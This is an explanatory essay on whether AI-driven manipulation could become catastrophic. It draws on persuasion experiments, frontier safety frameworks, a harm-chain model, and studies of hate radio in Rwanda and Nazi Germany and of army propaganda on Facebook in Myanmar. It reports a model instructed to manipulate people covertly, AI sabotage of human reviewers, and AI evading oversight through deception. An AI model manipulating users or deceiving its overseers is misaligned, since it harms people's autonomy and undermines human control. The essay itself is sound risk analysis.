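# Whether AI-enabled manipulation can reach catastrophic scale

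## What manipulation is and what would make it a catastrophe

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. The concern is mostly about chatbots built on large language models, which can converse on almost any subject and adjust to each reply, with millions of people at once. Some researchers and AI companies consider it a potentially catastrophic risk, alongside AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others see it as a real but ordinary harm, closer to advertising, fraud or propaganda, which societies already have ways of handling.

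### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the definitions used in Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation. It defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the target could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because it works by "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence and doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

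Suppose an adviser wants a client to move his savings into a certain fund. Showing him the fund's fees and past returns is rational persuasion. Dwelling on his fear of being poor in old age until he signs is manipulation, even if every sentence is true. Inventing the returns is deception, and threatening to send his private messages to his employer is coercion. Real conversations mix these methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good health research while shaming the client's body, and they concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice.

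They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the injury to a person's autonomy when someone bypasses their reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is harm that results from the changed belief or act, such as lost money or an assault. Manipulation always involves process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion can also cause outcome harm, as when sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

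El-Sayed and colleagues expected process harm to be a useful indicator of outcome harm, because people with impaired judgment should make worse choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the first large test of that idea, gave it only patchy support. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro when it had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with it when it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read information cards. The model could manipulate on instruction, and it could change both beliefs and behavior. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs and behavior changed.

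The number of manipulative sentences is a poor measure of damage, and the argument about catastrophe is almost entirely about outcomes. The companies' safety frameworks do not treat bypassing people's reasoning as a catastrophe in itself, though one could hold that doing so to a billion people is one, even if all they do afterwards is buy a slightly worse product.

### Why safety frameworks cover so little

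A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on the most severe risks from its most capable models. It states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do if a model has one, usually as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds specified safeguards or holds the model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework and to state in it when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Twelve companies had a framework by the time METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

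These policies cover only the few AI risks that might justify stopping a launch, and companies handle ordinary harms under other rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out how its members, the large American developers, choose those risks. The model has to add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines offer. The harm has to be severe and widespread, with a credible, though perhaps unlikely, path to it. The damage could also be sudden or irreversible, which leaves no time to learn from a first mistake. The Forum points to the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage.

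Manipulation fits this description awkwardly. Propaganda and fraud are old, so the danger that AI adds is hard to isolate, and much of the damage people fear would build up over months. The Forum also observes that governments generally agree on the risks in these frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI harms. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, says that even researchers dispute how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In METR's comparison of companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation as a covered risk, while OpenAI, which used to track persuasion, does not.

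### The harm chain

Between a message and a thousand deaths lie several steps, and people drop out at each of them. Expected harm is roughly a product:

harm = people reached × share who engage × share of those who change their minds × share of those who act × harm per act × (1 − share of the harm that others prevent)

The last factor stands for counter-persuasion, from rival messages or skeptical relatives, and for the response of institutions such as police, courts, election officials, and platforms that close the accounts.

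An example with invented numbers shows how the product changes with one of its factors. A group runs a chatbot campaign that urges violence against a minority. The campaign reaches 100 million people, 1% of them talk with the chatbot, 5% of those come to agree, and one in 1,000 of these converts attacks somebody. That makes 1 million conversations, 50,000 converts and 50 attackers. If each attack would kill one person and the police prevent half of them, the campaign kills 25 people, which is an atrocity but only one-fortieth of the British figure for a catastrophe. If only one convert in 100,000 acts, the expected toll drops to a quarter of one death, though the campaign is just as large and as convincing.

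A perfect persuader, who converted every person in those million conversations, would raise the toll from 25 to 500, still short of 1,000. A share, such as the fraction of people converted, can't exceed 100%, but the harm each attacker does has no such limit. If the 25 attackers who get past the police each had a weapon that killed 40 people, the toll would reach 1,000 with no improvement in persuasion.

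Researchers have measured the early links. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and points out that nearly all AI studies test only acceptance, on people who have already agreed to take part. In the paper's survey experiment, participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher was equally effective.

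To find an audience, Chen and colleagues then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. If those conversations had the same lasting effect as the ones in the experiment, they won over about four people. The team calculates that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

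In a version without the dollar, each conversation cost $3.68, of which five cents was for computing and nearly all the rest went on getting people's attention. The paper's headline comparison, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter by chatbot against $100 by video advertising, needs some care because it adjusts only the video's effect for real-life conditions. It cuts that effect to 1% of its size in the survey, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave. With the median expert's figure of 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbots ran on models that are now well out of date, and newer ones argue better, but better arguments can't persuade the 99 people in a hundred who never open the chat.

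### Averages, tails and weapons

A figure like 13 points is the average change across everyone exposed. That's the right measure for a vote, where small shifts in many people add up to a single result. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues study mild harms because a harm that is minor for each person may be large for a society.

The average effect is nearly useless for judging the risk of violence. The risk depends on a tail effect, a large change in a very small share of people, which experiments of normal size can't detect. The Gemini studies weren't designed to track later violence, but suppose that none of their 10,101 participants had turned violent. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of subjects to get the highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing no cases. That rate would be about one in 3,400, or about 30,000 people among 100 million users. Researchers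 also may not do participants real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues had to use stand-ins, such as whether people would commit a sum of money.

The harm chain has the same problem. Each share in it is a share of the people left from the previous step, who are not a random sample. A man who talks to a chatbot about his enemies every night is more likely than most people to be persuaded and to act, so rates from a general survey will understate the danger he poses. Survey rates can also overstate the danger. Judging by the transcripts, Chen and colleagues thought their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through the advertisements.

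The other distinction is between standalone and enabling harm. Standalone harm is damage that manipulation causes without any other dangerous capability, such as a riot or an election decided by lies. Enabling harm is damage done by another means, such as a weapon or a coup, that manipulation helped make possible, for instance by recruiting a chemist or talking a guard into opening a door. The invented campaign above moved from standalone to enabling harm when its attackers got the better weapon.

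The person manipulated may also be someone whose job is to supervise AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, also from the Seoul summit, lists an AI's ability to evade human oversight "by manipulation and deception" among possible severe risks. There is a little evidence on something similar. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, AI sabotage raised the error rate of 108 people by 40 percentage points in half an hour of work on long documents.

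Manipulation that enables a weapons attack or a coup easily meets the severity threshold, because the attack or coup itself causes the deaths. But if a company already restricts help with the weapon, a separate threshold for persuasion is justified only if it would stop attacks that the weapons safeguards would miss.

### The two cases in brief

People who fear a catastrophe point first to the falling price of skilled conversation tailored to one listener. It used to require a skilled person for each listener, and now it costs cents and is available to billions of people at once. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can change tactics with every reply and can work over long periods in steps too small to notice, in exchanges that no human reviews. The engagement problem that Chen and colleagues ran into may also be disappearing as chatbot use grows. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users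 by the time of Bengio and colleagues' report, up from 200 million a year earlier. Whoever controlled a system like that, whether its maker, a government or an intruder, could reach its users without buying advertisements.

Skeptics reply that attention is still scarce, because people who open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet don't want to hear about immigration. Both parties in an election can buy the same persuasive skill, so much of the effect cancels out. The effects also fade, as when 13 points fell to 5. Finally, institutions correct errors, and they have more time to do so when a campaign is slow and are more likely to notice it when it is big.

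This argument applies strongly to outside campaigns, such as Chen and colleagues' advertisements, but less to slanted advice from a system people already consult every day, because no rival takes part in those conversations. Fading can also be partial. When Chen and colleagues averaged answers to three immigration questions instead of using one, more than half of the initial effect remained after five weeks.

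### Outside the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident that, in experiments, AI-generated content shifts beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do. In the largest study they tabulate, with 76,977 participants, AI moved opinions on policy by 12 points. In another, AI-written propaganda moved readers by 21 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Akbulut and colleagues cite newer comparisons in which models were more persuasive than paid persuaders and political consultants.

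The report's conclusions about manipulation outside the laboratory are much more guarded. Malicious actors have tried to use AI to shift political opinions and to extract money or secrets, but there is limited evidence that it works better than human effort or that its use is widespread. AI companies that investigated influence operations run on their own systems found little sign that people shared the output widely, and only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues offer some reasons why manipulation may be harder in real life: distributing content often costs more than making it, people have more to lose from a wrong belief than they do in a survey, and they hear competing views. The findings on sharing and flagging cover only public posts, so they would miss manipulation in private conversations with a chatbot.

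The more troubling reports come from private conversations. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users. Some people have developed strong dependence or delusions, and some have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations were still under way when Bengio and colleagues wrote. If the chatbots did cause these deaths, they are rare, extreme effects of the kind that an average would hide.

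Researchers do not understand well how AI manipulation works, or whether AI can instill false beliefs as easily as true ones. Some experiments have found lasting effects, but few have tested them under realistic conditions. It is also unclear how fast the ability will grow. One study estimated a gain of about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Tailoring messages to the individual adds about 3 points in some studies and almost nothing in others, while training a model on whether it convinced its users does increase its effect. Labeling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are manipulated as often as anyone else. Bengio and colleagues think the risk could rise sharply as training methods improve and people come to depend on these systems, or could level off because of practical obstacles in everyday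 life.

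## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

One of the few attempts to count the people whom propaganda led to kill concerns Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that broadcast in Rwanda from July 1993 to July 1994. In its last months on air, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, many of them neighbors. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, later likened radio in Rwanda to the voice of God. RTLM's broadcasts may have caused tens of thousands of deaths, though later research supports a smaller role than its common description as a main cause of the genocide suggests.

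### The station and its backers

The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a Tutsi-led rebel army, invaded from Uganda in 1990, and President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a peace agreement with it in August 1993. Hutu hardliners founded RTLM in reaction to the peace process and to the non-partisan line of the state station, Radio Rwanda, according to *Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019). RTLM was nominally private, but the president backed it and it used Radio Rwanda's equipment. Ferdinand Nahimana, a co-founder who had run the state's information office, wrote editorials and gave the journalists scripts to read. The public received free radios in the months before the genocide.

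RTLM played popular music, ran gossip and phone-in shows, and quickly became the country's favorite station. Before April 1994 its presenters described Rwandan history as Tutsi oppression of Hutu, lumped Tutsi civilians together with the rebels and called them *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. On April 6 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane. Extremists took over the government within days, and RTLM in effect became its voice. Presenters now called for the extermination of the Tutsi. They named people to attack, said where to find them and read out the license plates of those trying to escape, as Danning (2018) recounts in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* According to Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) in *Propaganda and Conflict*, they also made it clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi.

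In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted Nahimana, his co-founder Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza and a newspaper editor of genocide, incitement and other crimes. Appeals judges threw out most of these convictions in 2007. One reason, according to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), was that the tribunal could punish only conduct in 1994, and the trial judges had relied partly on earlier acts. The two founders still received 30 and 32 years in prison, according to the news report *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007). The tribunal linked RTLM's programs to the crimes, but a criminal court doesn't have to estimate how many killings would have happened without the programs.

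### Using the hills as an experiment

Simply comparing places with and without RTLM would be misleading because the founders probably put their transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners. The main one stood on Mount Muhe, in a region where Hutu Power, the extremist coalition, had its political base. The economist Yanagizawa-Drott got around this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. An FM signal weakens with distance, and a hill in its path can block it. Two villages at the same altitude and distance from the transmitter may have very different reception because a ridge shelters one of them. Nobody chose where the ridges are, so this part of the variation in reception is close to random.

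He obtained the transmitters' specifications from a government agency and used engineering software to predict the signal in every 90-by-90-meter square of the country. From this he calculated the share of each village that had reception. His measure of participation came from the gacaca courts, local courts that tried genocide suspects. They had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence and 433,000 for violence as individuals. He calls the first category "militia violence" for simplicity, although it also covers planners and political leaders. For the 1,065 villages with usable data, he then estimated an equation of this form:

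log(people prosecuted) = β × radio coverage + controls + commune effect + error

The controls include distance from the transmitter, average altitude and how much the altitude varies within the village. The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune, a district of about ten villages. With these adjustments, β is the effect of having a signal. Yanagizawa-Drott checked whether the remaining variation in coverage was related to other characteristics of the villages, and found no statistically significant relation.

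Full RTLM coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no coverage. A village where 300 people would have taken part without RTLM would have had about 500 participants with full coverage. But on average, reception covered only about a fifth of a village's area, and only 104 villages had reception in at least half, so the national effect is much smaller than 62%.

Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbors within 10 kilometers could hear RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that extending the signal to one more person in nearby villages had about a fifth of the effect of extending it to one more person in the village itself, but the nearby villages had about 20 times as many people. He found no spillover for individual violence, and none from villages more than 10 kilometers away.

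He used the estimates to calculate how many people nationwide would have taken part without RTLM. The total was about 51,000 lower, a difference equal to 9.9% of everyone prosecuted. RTLM accounted for 6.5% of the individual violence and 29% of the militia violence. The militia share was about 22,000 people, some 16,000 of whom joined because of spillovers.

If the number of deaths was proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000. Yanagizawa-Drott calls this assumption speculative, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Militias probably did most of the killing and RTLM affected them most, which would raise the figure. But about three-quarters of all Tutsi in Rwanda were killed, so in many villages the extra attackers may have killed few people who would otherwise have survived.

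Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part, so he repeated the analysis with deaths of children, including adult children, that mothers reported in a household survey. Mortality was also higher where RTLM's reception was better, but only in families who had lived in the village during the genocide.

Another check, which found that reception of Radio Rwanda had no significant effect on violence, is harder to interpret. Yanagizawa-Drott takes this as evidence that RTLM's content mattered, because Radio Rwanda was less extreme. But Richards and colleagues point out that moderates had gradually left Radio Rwanda, and that the two stations were broadcasting similarly extreme material by the time the genocide began. If so, RTLM may have had more effect because listeners trusted its news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda's, rather than because of its content.

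### Reach, timing and the killers' own accounts

The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular view of RTLM in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). His condensed version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, sets out the evidence on where RTLM could be heard, when its broadcasts were at their worst and what reasons perpetrators gave.

The genocide took place across Rwanda, but RTLM's signal reached only part of the country. Straus had to rely on scattered evidence about its range, such as a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the two. Yanagizawa-Drott's data list it at 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the one in the capital, Kigali. But his data also imply that only about a fifth of the population had reception. The two researchers hardly disagree on this point, since a station that most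 people couldn't receive at home is unlikely to have caused most of the killing, and an estimate that it caused 10% is consistent with that.

The objection about timing rests partly on Straus's comparison of the dates on which violence began in different communes with four guesses at RTLM's coverage, none of which matched the dates well. He also found that the most inflammatory broadcasts on record came from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead. The tribunal's judgment listed only about ten cases in which an attack followed the broadcast of a name or place. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be a tiny fraction of the attacks.

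However, the evidence that early broadcasts were milder is thin. Only four of Straus's 34 translated transcripts definitely came from the first month, when the killing peaked. Richards and colleagues have since listed 251 RTLM transcripts in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, of which 147 have no available translation. Danning mentions a 2014 study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm in which killing started earlier in communes with better RTLM coverage.

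Straus's most direct evidence is a survey of 210 confessed and sentenced perpetrators, whom his team chose at random in 15 prisons in 2002. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part in the attacks, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most described being recruited in person. A core of local leaders and violent young men went from house to house, or to bars and markets, and gathered others for what they called self-defense.

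Straus has become less confident about such interviews, writing that something "does not add up" in what perpetrators tell researchers, because they shape their stories for the listener (Straus 2018). It's hard to say which way this would bias the answers about radio. Most of these men didn't blame the broadcasts, even though doing so could have given them an excuse.

The survey fits an effect of 10% fairly well. A man whose neighbor recruited him will name the neighbor, even if RTLM had incited the neighbor, so interviews miss most of what Yanagizawa-Drott calls spillover. And the 15% who said radio led them to take part were more likely to have been leaders and to have committed more violence. Straus concludes that RTLM had a "marginal but real" effect, partly by spurring on a few of the most violent men. He can't tell whether RTLM radicalized these men or men who were already radical liked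 to listen to it.

### Whether reception measures listening

Gordon Danning wrote a critique of Yanagizawa-Drott's study while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group. His main objection is that radio reception in a village is a poor measure of how many of its residents listened. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and markets. Rwandans also listened in groups, and they farmed on slopes, where the signal is better. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard.

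This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure, but it mostly suggests that the figure is too low. If people in villages with no signal also heard RTLM, the villages differed less in exposure than they seemed to, and the estimate misses part of the effect. More seriously, the terrain may have influenced both the signal and where people lived within a village, which could bias the result in either direction.

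Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict violence in the rest, repeating this with different random splits. Given two villages, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time when it included reception and 64.5% of the time when it did not. He argues that a variable that adds nothing to prediction probably isn't much of a cause.

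A modest cause can easily fail such a test, though. A one-standard-deviation difference in coverage changes participation by 12–13%, and villages differ far more than that for other reasons. Danning also removed the variable for a village's own reception, whereas most of the estimated effect on militias came from reception in neighboring villages. Still, his result is a reason not to treat 51,000 as a head count. The effect on individual violence is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and the confidence interval for the spillover effect extends down to about a quarter of the central estimate.

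Danning's other main evidence is a 2017 study in which Nyseth Brehm used the same data for whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing. But Yanagizawa-Drott excluded differences between communes because they are the most likely to reflect where the founders chose to put their transmitters. Danning concedes that a 10% effect is a modest claim, and that most interview-based research also finds that radio played some role.

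### Belief, permission or coordination

RTLM could have made people hate or fear Tutsi more. It could also have influenced people whose views of Tutsi stayed the same, by showing them that the authorities now allowed and expected killing. Or it could have helped men who were already willing to kill find their victims and each other.

The broadcasts encouraged fear with reports of rebel atrocities. Officials made it clear on air that killers could keep what they looted, and presenters portrayed Hutu who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. That was a credible threat, because soldiers and militias were killing thousands of Hutu moderates. The stations also broadcast names and license plates, which helped killers find their targets.

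*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) offers some evidence that radio can change what people think is expected of them without changing what they believe. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested a Rwandan radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, that promoted reconciliation ten years after the genocide. She recruited 480 adults in 12 communities, who met monthly for a year to listen to four episodes each time. In each matched pair of communities, one chosen at random heard *New Dawn* and the other heard a soap opera about health.

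The *New Dawn* listeners became more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that trusting others isn't naive and that their children could marry outside their group. Someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group would have had about a 40% chance after hearing the program. But listeners did not come to share the program's beliefs about how mass violence develops or whether bystanders share the blame.

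Their behavior also changed. At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and tapes to share and watched the discussion that followed. Someone usually proposed giving everything to the local authority. At least one person raised a different view in five of the six *New Dawn* communities, but in only one of the six health communities.

The experiment was small, and the line between beliefs and norms is sometimes blurry. For example, what a mother would tell her children about marriage is arguably her own opinion. The participants had also lived through the genocide, which may have made their beliefs about violence unusually firm. Soap operas about tolerance are also very different from calls for murder. But Paluck notes that research on the killers suggests the same thing, because many of them had no strong personal prejudice and killed when authorities and peers made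 it seem appropriate and necessary.

Coordination would explain another of Yanagizawa-Drott's results, that militia violence hardly rose when coverage was low but increased sharply once most of a village had reception. Joining an attack is safer when many others join too, so a broadcast is more effective when listeners know that their neighbors have also heard it. The estimates for different levels of coverage are too imprecise to settle the question, and Yanagizawa-Drott doesn't claim to have separated the mechanisms. But the lack of spillover in individual violence suggests that organized groups spread the effect from village to village.

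A chatbot user can't tell from a private conversation what the neighbors have heard. A chatbot may well be better than RTLM at changing one person's mind but worse at convincing a whole village that everyone is about to act. The operator could make up for this by telling users to meet or by publicizing how many of them agree, but each user would still have to believe the operator.

### What the state supplied

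The killings to which RTLM contributed were enabling harm on a huge scale. If the estimate of 50,000 deaths is roughly right, the broadcasts caused fifty times as many deaths as the British definition of a catastrophe requires. A company would still have to decide whether its severity threshold counts killings by soldiers and militias. The Rwandan state and its allies strengthened almost every link in the harm chain.

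The Rwandan authorities helped RTLM reach people by lending it equipment, and engagement was easy because radio was most people's only source of news. The authorities had even more influence on the share of people who acted. Local officials could call meetings and threaten those who stayed away. In the commune of Maraba, which had poor reception, the killing began almost two weeks after the president's death but only one day after his successor visited. Within four days most of the local Tutsi were dead. The state also increased the harm per act through its army and militias, which set up roadblocks and handed out weapons.

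The last factor in the chain, the share of the harm that others prevent, was close to zero because the people whose job was to stop murder were organizing it. Counter-persuasion may have helped a little. RTLM's effect was about half as strong in places where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, perhaps because more people there could read the independent newspapers.

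Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% estimate is for RTLM's effect under these conditions. The same broadcasts would probably have had a far smaller effect in a country whose police arrested the attackers, but he does not estimate that effect. He also does not account for the possibility that, without RTLM, Rwanda's leaders would have spread their message another way.

Outsiders could have jammed RTLM's broadcasts. Dallaire asked for this during the genocide, and the US Department of Defense estimated that it would cost about $4 million. American officials decided against it. The arguments at the time were that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and press freedom. RTLM stayed on air until the rebels took power in July.

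## Radio in Nazi Germany and Facebook in Myanmar

The Rwandan state did so much to turn RTLM's broadcasts into killings that the case can't show what the broadcasts would have done without the state's help. Germany offers a partial answer, because the same radio network served the Nazis' opponents before it served the Nazis. Myanmar is closer to the present, since its army spread hatred through Facebook, a foreign company's platform. But nobody has measured how much violence those posts caused.

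### German radio under two governments

The state controlled broadcasting in the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler's rule. In the republic's last years, it introduced political news that favored the government and worked against the Nazis. Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and his government then used the same network to campaign for the election of March 5, the last in which other parties could compete.

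To find out what difference this made, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared places with good and bad reception (*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, 2015). As in Yanagizawa-Drott's study of Rwanda, they predicted signal strength from the transmitters' position and power and allowed for other differences between the places.

While the Weimar government ran the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. The effect reversed during the campaign of early 1933. Radio then helped the Nazis enroll new party members as they consolidated the dictatorship.

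The reversal is the best evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If the places with good reception had simply been less sympathetic to the Nazis for some reason the researchers missed, they would have been just as unsympathetic in March 1933, when the transmitters were still in the same locations. A hidden difference between places could explain the result only if it changed direction in the same few weeks as the programs did.

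The Weimar period also shows how little a monopoly over one channel can achieve. The Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, although their opponents controlled every radio transmitter. Pro-government radio news slowed this rise but fell far short of stopping it. The Nazis could still reach voters through newspapers, rallies and door-to-door canvassing, and many households had no radio.

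By March 1933 the Nazis' opponents had lost most of these freedoms. The new government had banned Communist newspapers and arrested thousands of people. Adena and colleagues compared places within Germany, so their results don't attribute to radio the effects of terror that affected the whole country equally. But the terror may still have made radio more persuasive by removing people who would have answered it.

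### Where Nazi propaganda backfired

Once the Nazis were in power, radio propaganda also led ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts had the most effect where antisemitism had historically been high. Where it had been low, the broadcasts backfired, and places with better reception had fewer such acts than similar places with worse reception.

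The researchers' evidence of earlier antisemitism went as far back as the Black Death pogroms of the fourteenth century. Radio can't have caused those, so the study avoids the difficulty Straus had in telling cause from effect among RTLM's listeners.

A weakness of the study is that antisemitism, unlike signal strength, wasn't distributed almost at random. Towns with a history of pogroms probably differed from other towns in many ways, such as their trade, religion or schooling, and one of these could explain why their residents responded differently to the broadcasts. The study also can't show why the propaganda backfired. Perhaps people who had Jewish friends and customers were disgusted by what they heard and became more careful about whom they helped, or perhaps they stopped trusting the radio altogether.

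Either way, the result contradicts the idea that a skilled enough propagandist can make any population violent. The Nazis had a monopoly on broadcasting, no legal opposition and years to repeat themselves, yet their antisemitic broadcasts backfired in some towns. In towns already hostile to Jews, the broadcasts seem to have activated an old hatred, and listeners could act on it by denouncing Jews to a police force ready to receive their reports.

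Adena and colleagues do not estimate how many deaths radio caused. The police, the army and camp staff carried out the murder of Europe's Jews, much of it outside Germany and far from these transmitters.

### The Myanmar army's hidden pages

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, western Myanmar. The UN's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) is the main account of what happened to them in 2017. Decades of exclusionary laws had left most Rohingya stateless, and they needed permission to travel or marry. In 2012, a months-long hate campaign of publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops preceded violence that killed at least 192 people and displaced more than 140,000.

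On August 25, 2017, the Rohingya armed group ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 outposts, killing 12 members of the security forces. The army responded within hours, in hundreds of villages. Soldiers shot people as they fled, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned families in their homes. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Within a year, nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh.

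Eight days after the ARSA attacks, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, posted openly on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job" left by earlier governments. ("Bengali" implies that the Rohingya are foreigners.) The army also ran a secret operation on Facebook, which five people described to the New York Times for an investigation that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic highly secretive Facebook campaign*. Hundreds of military personnel, working in shifts at bases near the capital, set up fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities and posted inflammatory content on them when most people were online.

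UN investigators who collect evidence for prosecutions later confirmed the army's role. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages that Facebook had taken down. Many shared administrators or posted from the same internet addresses, and identical material often appeared on several pages within minutes. The investigators concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the army. The network published 10,485 items of hate speech between July and December 2017, according to Prothom Alo's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

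The army's celebrity pages attracted an audience, which Chen and colleagues' advertisements had failed to do. The army drew people in with entertainment and showed them political content afterwards.

### What Facebook did and what it admitted

The mission wrote that for most users in Myanmar, "Facebook is the Internet". The company was badly prepared. It had too few moderators who understood the language, according to local organizations, and its software had trouble with Myanmar's fonts.

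The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) describes a Facebook post that accused a human rights defender of cooperating with the mission and called him a traitor. Users shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death. The mission's investigators reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the investigators went through a personal contact, but months afterwards they found at least 16 copies still online.

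Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow" to act on hatred in Myanmar, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Congress the same. In August 2018, a year after the worst violence, the company removed 52 pages and 18 accounts with almost 12 million followers, and banned Min Aung Hlaing. It also said that it had found 46 pages and 12 accounts that posed as independent sources of news and opinion while covertly spreading the army's messages. Facebook did not admit causing the violence, and it told the mission that it could not provide figures for hate speech in Myanmar.

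Facebook's moderation in Myanmar is still patchy. Nearly a decade after the expulsions, Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* assessed 232 hateful posts. Half disappeared while the group was monitoring them, but most of the rest stayed up even after it reported them and appealed.

It is harder to tell what Facebook's own software contributed. The software decides which posts each user sees first, and it may have shown hateful posts to many people who would never have looked for them. The legal scholar Emma Irving argued this in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Opinio Juris, 2018), citing reports that posts that appeal to anger, fear and tribalism do better on Facebook and become more visible. The propagandists seem to have believed this too. Amnesty International cites research by Victoire Rio, who found that the army and Ma Ba Tha,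 a Buddhist nationalist organization, together employed hundreds of full-time staff to make the most of Facebook's amplification.

This makes it likely that the ranking software helped spread the posts, but it doesn't show how much. Measuring that would require comparing how many people saw the posts with how many would have seen them if Facebook had listed posts by date, and only Facebook has those records. The mission's main report criticizes Facebook's response as slow and ineffective but doesn't estimate the effect of ranking.

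### Why the evidence is weaker than for radio

In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict, Time reported. The mission's detailed findings, published six months later, were more cautious. The mission had no doubt that hate speech, including on Facebook, had raised tensions and helped make people more receptive to calls for violence. But it said independent researchers still needed to find out how much Facebook had increased the violence itself. Amnesty International's claim of a "significant risk" that the posts would lead to violence is likewise a judgment about danger rather than a measured effect.

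The German and Rwandan studies compared places that received a broadcast with similar places that did not. No one has made such a comparison for Myanmar. It would require records of who attacked whom, and villages whose access to Facebook differed for reasons unrelated to ethnic hostility, such as when a phone company put up a mast. Even then, the comparison might not show Facebook's effect, because many of the killers came from outside the villages.

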